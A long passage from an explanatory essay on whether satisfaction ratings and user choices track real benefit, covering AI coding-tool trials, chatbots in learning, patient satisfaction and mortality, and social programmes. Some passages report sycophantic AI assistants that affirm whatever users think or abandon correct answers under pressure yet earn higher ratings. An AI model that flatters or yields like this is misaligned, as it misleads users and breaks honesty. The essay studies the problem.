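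In other cases, people's choices agree with their ratings, but both conflict with what happens later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled versions of an AI: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever the user thought, a neutral one, and one that challenged the user. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version more often praised its objective advice.

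In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to versions of the AI. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they reported being less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that the AI came close to making people feel as well understood as their friends and family did, and that this made those relationships seem less satisfying by comparison.

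The difference is small. The two experiments also used different people, so we don't know whether those who would choose the sycophantic AI are the ones whose satisfaction falls. Still, a company that checked its ratings against users' choices would have found that they agreed, and might have felt reassured. After a brief conversation, people rate and choose an AI based on the same impression, so their choice adds little new information.

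### Products that people use and wish did not exist

A choice can also mislead when it depends on what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with incentives to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms benefited their users. When the researchers also counted the harm a popular platform does to people who are not on it, the estimated benefit became negative.

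According to a summary of an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users wanted to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a time while others in their network stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. The published abstract gives no sums.

Taken at face value, the TikTok figures mean that students value being the only person without the app at $59 less than the present situation, and a campus where nobody has it at $28 more. The $87 difference is roughly the harm of being left out. Each student is therefore better off staying on TikTok, whatever they think of it, but staying adds to the pressure on the others. The usual measure would count the $59 as a benefit to the user, although much of it is the value of avoiding a harm that the app's popularity created.

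In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy paper based on the same research, Bursztyn and colleagues report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished everyone would lose. Yet almost all the users in the sample would pay for access while others still had it, according to a summary from Brookings (2026), the research institute that published the paper. Both answers make sense, because losing a platform along with everyone else is different from losing it alone.

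The value of a rival product also depends on who else uses it. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when a proposed ban would remove everybody from TikTok than when they alone left it. A student who is free to switch apps may still have no better alternative until friends switch too.

These were college students, whose social lives may depend unusually heavily on such apps, and they may have been too hopeful when imagining a campus without them. But the results affect how to read the Facebook experiment. Its participants left Facebook while most other people stayed, so any harm from missing out should have made leaving less attractive. Their well-being rose anyway, and the gain might have been larger if everyone had left.

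### When a choice counts as evidence

Choices are most informative when people have real alternatives, know how things turned out, and are little influenced by habit or social pressure. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment came close to meeting these conditions when they decided whether to keep or return an item. Workers deciding whether to resign also come fairly close, although many have no other job to go to.

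Leaving is usually better evidence of how satisfied people are than staying. People who leave a familiar job or service give up something they know, often at some expense or inconvenience, which is hard to explain unless they are dissatisfied. People who stay may be content, but they may also have no alternative, have stopped thinking about it, or be waiting for their friends to move first. A high rate of return visits is therefore only weak support for a high rating, while a high rate of departures is a serious reason to doubt it.

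Researchers can get stronger evidence from people's choices by changing the conditions of the choice. They can hide brand names, let people try several products for long enough to see results, or pay regular users to stop for a month and then ask again what the product is worth to them. The Facebook valuations changed after such a break, which is a reason to give more weight to choices people make after trying the alternative.

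A student who has used two AI tutors for a term may freely choose one over the other without knowing which taught her more. Finding that out requires comparing her marks with those of similar students.

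## Do people who feel helped perform better?

Some kinds of help have results that researchers can measure, such as an exam mark or the time a job took. Researchers can compare these results with how much people felt the help benefited them.

Researchers who test software usually measure whether people complete their tasks (effectiveness), how quickly they do so (efficiency) and how much they like the product (satisfaction). In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) reanalysed the raw data from dozens of such tests to see how closely these measures correlate. Satisfaction and effectiveness were usually only weakly related. Users' impressions of things researchers can also measure, such as how long a task took, were generally poor predictors of the measurements.

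A weak correlation between satisfaction and performance makes a rating nearly useless for judging individual cases. If the correlation is 0.2 and both follow bell curves, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen users will also be the better performer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.87, which *Putting HUMANS first* found between satisfaction and completed steps, the figure would be 84%.

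Neither figure would show whether the product improved anyone's performance, which researchers can test by withholding it at random.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this question with AI coding tools in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

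Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, but they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models of the time. They logged how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer requested, and usually recorded their screens. After completing 246 tasks in total, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

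The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. The last column below applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less time | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less time | 62 minutes |
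| Programmers' forecast | 24% less time | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less time | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more time | 119 minutes |

Because the study included so few programmers, its estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown may have been slight. But even a 2% slowdown would contradict the programmers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time.

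The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. Judging the effect of AI was harder, because they would have had to know how long the same task would have taken the other way, and nobody did the same task twice.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and surveys. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code. The slowdown also seemed larger on familiar kinds of task, where the AI had less to add. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these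 causes.

The study was not blinded, and several programmers said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. However, those who reported using it normally were also slower with it. People may also have done more thorough work with AI, which would make the extra time worthwhile. The evidence on this is mixed, though the programmers who reported doing more than the task required were slowed down less than the others.

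AI has sped programmers up in other trials. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues, who measured a 56% speed-up when programmers wrote a very simple web server. AI may well speed up people working on unfamiliar code or small new projects, even though it slowed the experts in the METR trial. That trial is therefore poor evidence about AI coding tools in general, but it does give good evidence that experienced people can use a tool for weeks without noticing whether it makes them faster or slower.

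### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

AI tools improved quickly, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

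The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier. Timing the tasks had become harder too, since some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

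An invented example shows how the missing tasks distort the result. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks take 100 minutes with or without AI, while the other half take 100 minutes by hand and 40 with AI. Allowing AI then cuts the average time from 100 minutes to 70. If the programmer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time saved.

For this reason METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low. It also thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI was more likely to be speeding programmers up in early 2026 than a year before. METR itself calls such self-reports quite unreliable, and programmers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. But the returning programmers' measured times also shifted towards a speed-up, and the tools had changed a great deal. It seems reasonable to believe that AI was by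 then speeding up many programmers, though by how much is unclear.

People who refuse to work without AI give something up, and the previous section gave reasons to take such choices seriously. But their refusal may reflect a preference for easier work more than a gain in speed. After the first trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, although it had slowed down most of the group's work.

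### Speed and value

Because its trials were becoming harder to run, METR also ran a survey. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

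Someone can honestly report both a large speedup and a much smaller gain in value. Suppose they spend four hours of the day on their usual work, which AI doesn't affect, and four hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same work would take 24 hours without AI instead of eight, so they are three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as six hours of usual work, the day's output is worth ten hours of usual work instead of eight, a gain of 25%. People who judge the benefit by how long each item would have taken by hand will overestimate it, because they would never have made most of those items without AI.

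METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimated that AI had cut the time those tasks took by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The author considers these figures a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The value answers in the survey may be too high as well. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

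METR used several versions of the value question partly to check that people answered consistently, and it removed only 3% of responses for serious anomalies. Consistency is a weak test of accuracy, because a person with a settled but mistaken belief will answer every version consistently. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the recollection would be hard to accept without a check.

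### Feeling that one has learned

The gap between feeling helped and performing better can be harder to notice in learning, because students often don't discover what they failed to learn until an exam or a later course.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to either a polished lecture or a class on the same material in which they tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. Afterwards, all the students rated how much they had learned and took a test, and the groups swapped methods for the next topic. Students felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored lower on the tests that followed them.

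Students' ratings of a professor can be a misleading guide to how well those students will do in later courses. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for compulsory courses, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires later courses that build on it. Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get good ratings, but students of highly rated professors tended to do worse in the later courses than students of lower-rated professors.

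An administrator who checked the ratings against the first exam would therefore have been falsely reassured, because the exam had the same fault as the ratings. Some professors may have taught closely to that exam, while others may have given students a deeper understanding of the subject but been less popular and produced lower marks at first. Students were assigned to professors at random, so better students choosing better-liked professors cannot explain the pattern.

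AI can widen the gap between feeling helped and performing better by doing part of the work that students are supposed to practise. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, compared high-school mathematics students in Turkey who practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that teachers had helped design to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. Both AI groups did better than the group without AI on the practice problems, and the tutor group did best. On a later exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as them.

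Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the AI tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Their practice scores must have encouraged them. Those scores accurately measured what a student and a chatbot could do together, but they were a much weaker measure of what the student could do alone.

The gap doesn't appear in every study. Kewenig and colleagues, reviewing this research, cite field studies in which AI improved students' work while they could use it but lowered their performance in closed-book exams. They also cite a comparison of courses at a large American university that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades, and no difference in how well students said they understood the material.

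Lee and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.27) between learners' ratings of an AI tutor and their measured learning. Some of this may reflect differences in skill level. Advanced learners gave the highest ratings and had the least left to learn, so combining the levels would produce a negative correlation even if ratings and gains were unrelated within each one. But the correlation was also negative among novices (−0.21) and intermediate learners (−0.36), although only the intermediate figure was statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign learners to pleasant or unpleasant sessions, so people who struggled may have both learned more and enjoyed the session less.

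Lee and colleagues also asked a narrower question, whether the tutor had given too much information at once, and the answers were slightly better related to learning gains. Advanced learners who said yes tended to gain less (−0.30). There was no clear relation in the other two groups.

### Why easy work feels like progress

People can seldom directly observe how much they have learned or how much time they have saved, so they have to infer both from how the work feels. Fluency, psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information or carries out a task, is often a reasonable clue, since people usually find things easier once they have learned them. But a clear speaker or a capable tool also makes work feel easy, and people can mistake that ease for their own progress.

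Deslauriers and colleagues explain their result by how students judge their own learning. Students take the ease of following a good lecture as a sign of understanding. Struggling with a problem in class makes them aware of what they don't know, and they take the effort as a sign of poor learning even though it is helping them.

The experiment on business briefs by Kewenig and colleagues fits this account. People who had to plan first wrote better briefs, but they rated the AI less helpful and found the work more mentally demanding. When both groups then used the same ordinary interface for a second task, the people who had planned first still wrote better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. There was some evidence that they also remembered the topics better three days later.

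Ease may also partly explain the results of the METR trial. One programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference. People may remember an hour spent partly waiting for the AI as shorter than an hour spent struggling with code.

The programmers' expectations could also explain their mistake. They forecast a 24% time saving and afterwards reported 20%, so doing the work barely changed their estimate. They may have reported what they already believed about AI rather than how the work felt. The trial can't separate these two influences, and both may have contributed.

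Effort isn't proof of learning either. A confusing lecture also feels hard, and Lee and colleagues' overloaded learners had a fair complaint. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort than others but wrote better letters afterwards without help. The AI had shown them good examples, which may be a more efficient way to learn this skill than repeated attempts. So a developer would be wrong to assume from low ratings that a tutor is making students think, or from high ratings that they are learning.

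Ratings can also fall when an assistant is right and the user disagrees with it. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI told to put accuracy before agreement answered 81.9% of test questions correctly after repeated pressure to change its answers, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. People who discussed policy with the more accurate version were about 0.6 points less satisfied on a five-point scale. An extremely agreeable version was correct only 8.7% of the time after pressure, but people were about half a point more satisfied with it than with the accurate one. The accuracy figures came from a separate test, so the people giving these ratings had not seen the assistant abandon those correct answers.

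### Where feelings and results agree

People judge their performance best when they can see the result. Users of the spoken assistants in *Putting HUMANS first* could hear whether the assistant had completed a step, and their satisfaction closely tracked its success. The METR programmers could predict roughly how long a task would take because they had years of finished tasks to compare it with. Air Force Academy students also judged fairly well which professors would help them pass the next exam.

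People are worse at judging whether they were helped when the benefit arrives later or depends on a comparison they never see. Programmers who have used AI for every task for a year may have no recent memory of working without it, and few patients who use chatbots to judge symptoms find out what a doctor would have told them.

A practical remedy is to let people compare their performance with and without AI. Students could take a short test without the AI before rating it. Programmers could spend a few weeks tossing a coin to decide which tasks to do without AI, and log how long each task takes. Both groups would then have some evidence for their ratings. METR's second trial suggests that the programmers most convinced that AI helps them would be the least willing to try this.

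## Do satisfied patients have better health?

A patient can't go through the same illness twice, with and without treatment, but researchers can check whether the patients most satisfied with their care end up healthier than others. The best-known study found that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die.

### A national study of American patients

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used data on 51,946 adults from a survey that follows a national sample of Americans for two years. All had visited a doctor or clinic at least once in the year before they answered five questions about their care. Four asked how often clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. The fifth asked them to rate all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers and divided people into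 four groups, from least to most satisfied.

They then compared the groups' use of health care in the following year. They also had death records for 36,428 people, covering 3.9 years on average. They adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

| Outcome | Most satisfied group, compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
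|---|---|---|
| Odds of any emergency visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of any hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on health care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death at any given time | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

The result for emergency visits was borderline (p = 0.06). Mortality did not rise steadily with satisfaction, since the two middle groups hardly differed from the least satisfied. About 3.8% of people died during the study, so a 26% higher risk means roughly one extra death for every 100 people over four years.

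### Did doctors harm patients by pleasing them?

Fenton and colleagues suggest that overtreatment may explain the deaths. Patients often ask for tests or drugs that will do them little good, they tend to be happier when the doctor agrees, and unnecessary care can injure people. The researchers cite studies of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, that found higher satisfaction with some aspects of care, higher mortality and no better quality in regions that treated patients more intensively. But their own survey did not record whether care was necessary or whether patients had asked for it.

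The size of the mortality difference also makes overtreatment an unlikely explanation for most of it. In a commentary quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, an online discussion of the study, Brenda Sirovich was concerned that the excess of deaths far exceeded the excess of hospital admissions. After adjustment, about one more person in every 100 was admitted to hospital in the second year among the most satisfied patients than among the least satisfied. If that gap lasted four years, there would be about four extra admissions and one extra death, so hospital care would have to kill roughly a quarter of the additional patients. At the bottom of the confidence interval the figure would be about 4%, which is still high for patients whose care was supposedly optional. Drugs could account for some deaths, but probably not for most of the mortality difference.

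### Were the satisfied patients sicker?

People with serious illnesses see their doctors more often and may come to rely on them, so they could be both more satisfied and more likely to die. Elliott, Haviland and colleagues (2013) found a small difference of this kind among 402,593 people in private Medicare plans. Those who died within a year of answering a survey reported 2% better experiences of getting care quickly than survivors did.

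Fenton and colleagues had some evidence against this explanation. Among the most satisfied patients, 27.9% called their own health excellent, compared with 15.7% of the least satisfied. When the researchers left out the sickest patients, the extra risk of death among the most satisfied rose from 26% to 44%. So the most satisfied were not obviously sicker when they answered the survey, but some may have had illnesses that it measured poorly.

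Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019). They used data on 92,952 people from earlier and later rounds of the same survey, counted deaths during each person's two years in the survey, and added the adjustments in stages. The table gives each group's odds of death compared with the least satisfied group.

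| Satisfaction group | Adjusted for age, income and other social factors | Also adjusted for self-reported health | Also adjusted for smoking, chronic conditions and use of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3% lower | 28% higher | 29% higher |
| Third | 9% lower | 43% higher | 46% higher |
| Most satisfied | 9% lower | 57% higher | 59% higher |

None of the differences in the first column was statistically significant. The link appeared only after Jerant and colleagues adjusted for health. They argue that if hidden illness explained the link, adjusting for illness should have weakened it.

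However, adjusting for self-rated health could have created the link if people differ in how generously they rate things. Suppose two patients both describe their health as "very good", but one gives high marks to everything, including her doctor, and the other rarely gives high marks. The first patient is probably in worse health. Among people who rate their health the same, the more satisfied ones will then tend to be sicker, even if satisfaction and health are unrelated in the population.

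Some of Jerant and colleagues' results fit this account. Among people with similar self-rated health, the most satisfied had slightly more chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital stays. Adjusting for those differences did not weaken the link with mortality, but a count of conditions shows little about how severe they are. The survey data can't show whether differences in rating habits are large enough to explain the whole result.

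The link also appeared only in women. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution, because a difference between groups found by searching the data may well be due to chance. If overtreatment explained the link, it would have to harm women much more than men.

Measuring satisfaction before spending doesn't show which one led to the other. Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, tested the reverse order with 10,157 people from the same survey. Both better self-reported health and higher spending in 2010 predicted higher satisfaction in 2011. Someone who values medicine may see doctors often and think well of them year after year, without one causing the other.

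### Using different patients for the rating and the outcome

These problems arise partly because the same person supplies both the rating and the outcome. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided most of them by measuring ratings and outcomes in separate samples of each clinician's patients. They used insurance claims to estimate how much unnecessary care the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians received, counting eight services, including scans for ordinary back pain and cervical cancer screening for older women at low risk. They took the ratings from a much smaller patient survey, with very little overlap between the two samples.

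Sanghavi and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings were almost the same however much unnecessary care their patients received, which is evidence against the idea that doctors earn good ratings by overtreating. When they divided the clinicians into ten groups by the amount of unnecessary care, average ratings differed between groups by at most 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. The one exception was waiting time, which the patients who received the most unnecessary care rated 0.448 points lower. The researchers suggest that badly organised practices may order tests instead of spending time thinking about the patient.

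This is better evidence about doctors' incentives than the mortality studies provide, though patients could still have chosen doctors who shared their preference for tests. Patients may still mind being refused. In earlier research that Jerant and colleagues cite, patients whose requests were denied gave lower ratings, but such refusals may be too rare, or too well explained, to affect a doctor's average.

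The study did not measure deaths, so it can't explain the mortality result directly. But it weakens the overtreatment explanation, which requires satisfaction and unnecessary care to be correlated. Unmeasured illness and rating habits seem more likely to explain most of the link.

### Why highly rated hospitals can be safer

Most other research has found that good ratings and good care go together. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019), 77% showed a positive association, 22% showed none and under 1% showed a negative one. The percentages presumably count associations within the studies, because one study out of 55 would be nearly 2%.

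That count doesn't show how strong the associations were, and some of the outcomes in the review were patients' own reports of their health. In another review, *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) similarly found that better experiences went with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and closer adherence to recommended treatment. Satisfaction could plausibly improve health through adherence, since patients who trust a doctor may be more willing to take their medication.

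Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals. Boulding, Glickman and colleagues (2011), in *Relationship between patient satisfaction with inpatient care and hospital readmission within 30 days*, found that hospitals with higher ratings had lower 30-day readmission rates. Tsai, Orav and Jha (2015), in *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Surgical Care in US Hospitals*, found that highly rated hospitals had lower death and readmission rates after surgery. Trinh and colleagues report research by Tsai and colleagues in which Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient for major surgery at highly rated hospitals, mainly because patients needed less care afterwards.

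Boulding's study found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions. Trinh and colleagues describe this as a comparison of patients, but the same relation need not hold between patients. In the invented example below, two hospitals each treat 500 severely ill patients and 500 with milder illnesses. Hospital A gives better care, so fewer of its patients die in the following year and more are satisfied. In both hospitals, the severely ill receive more attention and are more often satisfied than the other patients. Satisfaction itself has no effect on survival.

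| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied patients | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Deaths among satisfied patients | 5.4% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Deaths among dissatisfied patients | 3.5% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Deaths among all patients | 5.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

A patient choosing a hospital by its ratings would correctly pick A. A researcher comparing individual patients would find that the satisfied ones died more often, and might wrongly conclude that pleasing patients is dangerous. Averaging over many patients evens out much of the difference between them, so a hospital's score can be a fair guide to its care even when one patient's score is a poor guide to that patient's prospects.

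Comparing hospitals can also be misleading, because a hospital with more nurses or richer patients may have both better ratings and better outcomes. Raising its ratings with nicer food would not make it safer, which matters now that Medicare bases part of hospitals' payments on patient surveys.

The hospital evidence is also less consistent than the reviews' totals suggest. Goodrich and Lazenby (2022), in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which ratings were higher at hospitals with lower mortality but were unrelated to complications or readmissions. The readmission result conflicts with Boulding's. Studies of individuals do not always find that satisfied patients do worse. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites one in which, in several ethnic groups, lung cancer patients who reported better experiences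 with specialists had lower mortality.

### Antibiotics in English general practice

Antibiotics are a clearer case of patients wanting something that often won't help them, because most coughs and colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England* (Ashworth, White and colleagues, 2016) compared practices' prescribing with their scores in the national patient survey. Practices that prescribed fewer antibiotics tended to have lower satisfaction scores. The relation was modest, but careful prescribing could still lower a practice's ranking.

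The comparison doesn't prove that the prescriptions caused the higher scores. The practices may have differed in other ways, and the researchers measured the total volume of antibiotics, some of which patients needed. The result also conflicts less with Sanghavi and colleagues' than it first appears to, because none of their eight services was an antibiotic, and patients may care more about leaving with a prescription than about an extra blood test.

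Doctors may be able to refuse patients' requests without losing their goodwill. Fenton and colleagues cite several studies in which patients who didn't get what they asked for remained satisfied when the doctor dealt with the worry behind the request. Such conversations take longer, and a busy practice may not have time for them.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

A randomised experiment removes the problem that satisfied patients differ from others to begin with. In 2008 Oregon had fewer places in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, than people who wanted them, so it drew names by lottery. Researchers could then compare people who won the chance to apply with people who entered and lost.

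Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that, in the first year, winners of the insurance lottery used more health care, had less financial strain from medical bills and rated their health better. Much of the improvement in self-rated health appeared in a survey soon after coverage began, before winners had received most of the extra care.

In *The Oregon Experiment*, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) examined participants in person about two years after the lottery. They found no significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol or average blood sugar. But insurance reduced depression, as measured by a screening questionnaire, and largely removed the risk of very high medical bills.

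One reading is that people felt healthier without being physically healthier. Medical treatment can't explain an improvement that came before it, but relief at being insured can. Participants knew whether they were insured, since insurance has no equivalent of a sham operation. If so, judging the programme by self-rated health would overestimate its medical benefit.

Alternatively, the reports may have reflected real benefits that the clinical tests couldn't detect. Less depression is better health, and less fear of debt makes people better off whether or not it counts as health. The tests covered only a few conditions, and two years may be too short for some treatments to show their effects.

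The experiment could also have missed real physical improvements. Many lottery winners never enrolled, so any effect of insurance was much smaller in a comparison of all winners with all losers. Suppose 20 of every 100 people have high blood pressure and insurance brings it under control for five of them. If only one winner in four gains coverage because of the lottery, high blood pressure will be 1.25 percentage points less common among winners than among losers. With 6,000 people in each group, a study would fail to find a significant difference about 60% of the time. The lack of a significant change in Oregon therefore rules out large improvements but not modest, worthwhile ones.

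Self-rated health is also related to physical health. In Jerant and colleagues' study, people who called their health poor had about four times the odds of dying within the survey period as those who called it excellent, after adjustment for social factors and other self-reported health measures. But people's ratings differ for many reasons, including disease, so this comparison does not show that when insurance raises someone's rating, their risk of death falls to match.

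Results from more specific questions give some support to the first reading. Baicker and colleagues found that insurance improved people's scores on a mental health questionnaire but did not significantly improve their scores on a physical health one. Answers to a single question about general health probably reflected much of the relief along with any physical change. Contact with doctors can also lower ratings by making people aware of illnesses they didn't know they had. This may be partly why people in the Indian state of Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar, even though they live longer.

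## Can participants tell whether a programme helped them?

Winners of Oregon's insurance lottery rated their own health, and researchers separately estimated how the insurance had affected it. Many surveys instead ask participants directly whether a programme helped them, so participants have to guess how they would have fared without it. Where organisers assigned places at random, researchers can check those answers against a measured effect.

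### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, began planning an experiment to prevent delinquency. According to *Cures That Harm* (2009), he thought a devoted adult from outside the family might help even a boy from a terrible home become a useful citizen.

Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police recommended boys from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. The organisers chose "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a troublemaker. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, including health, intelligence and discipline at home (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). The organisers used these ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would join the programme.

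The programme ran from 1939 to 1945, and the boys were mostly about ten when it began. Counsellors visited each family twice a month on average, for about five years. McCord (1978) reports in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* that the counsellors worked on family problems with about a third of the boys, arranged tutoring for over half and sent a quarter to summer camps. More than 100 boys received medical or psychiatric care. The other boys in the pairs only supplied information about themselves. When wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some boys, they also dropped each boy's match, leaving 253 pairs.

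The first two follow-ups found no benefit. By 1956, when the participants were in their twenties, 107 of the treated men and 95 of the untreated had been convicted of a serious crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men again in the late 1970s through court, hospital and alcoholism-treatment records, and sent them questionnaires. Two-thirds of those who responded felt the programme had been helpful (McCord, 1990, *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*).

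The records and questionnaires suggested otherwise. Treated men were more likely than untreated men to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related condition such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They had less prestigious jobs and more often found their work unsatisfying. Among men with a conviction, the treated were more likely to have another. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, a page by the team that now runs the study, says the treated men did no better on any outcome.

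### Did the programme really do harm?

McCord found some support for the idea that the programme had raised the boys' expectations and that later life disappointed them. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had attended the summer camps, so she later favoured the explanation that they had learned bad behaviour from one another there. But counsellors chose who went to camp, and if they tended to send the boys who worried them most, those boys might have done worse anyway.

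There are also reasons to doubt that the programme did harm. Welsh and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which the untreated boys started with a slight advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics. The finding on repeat convictions compares only men who had already offended, and the coin toss did not guarantee that treated and untreated offenders were alike. Welsh and colleagues also followed the men into old age and found no significant difference between the treated and untreated men in when or how they died.

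The evidence that the programme failed to prevent crime is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. But if the two-thirds of respondents who called it helpful meant that it had improved their adult lives, even a finding of no effect would be hard to reconcile with their answers. Some may have meant that they enjoyed the trips or liked their counsellor, which could well have been true. McCord obtained interviews or questionnaires from only about two-thirds of the men in the study, and those with fond memories may have been more willing to reply.

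### Job training in the United States

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) uses a clearer survey question and a much larger experiment. The Job Training Partnership Act funded the main federal training programme for disadvantaged Americans from 1982 to 1998. In the late 1980s, 16 local offices randomly assigned 20,601 applicants either to the programme or to a control group that could not join it. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the training or other assistance had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job".

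The table combines the answers with the effects from a later version of the work (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012). The effects cover the first 18 months, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

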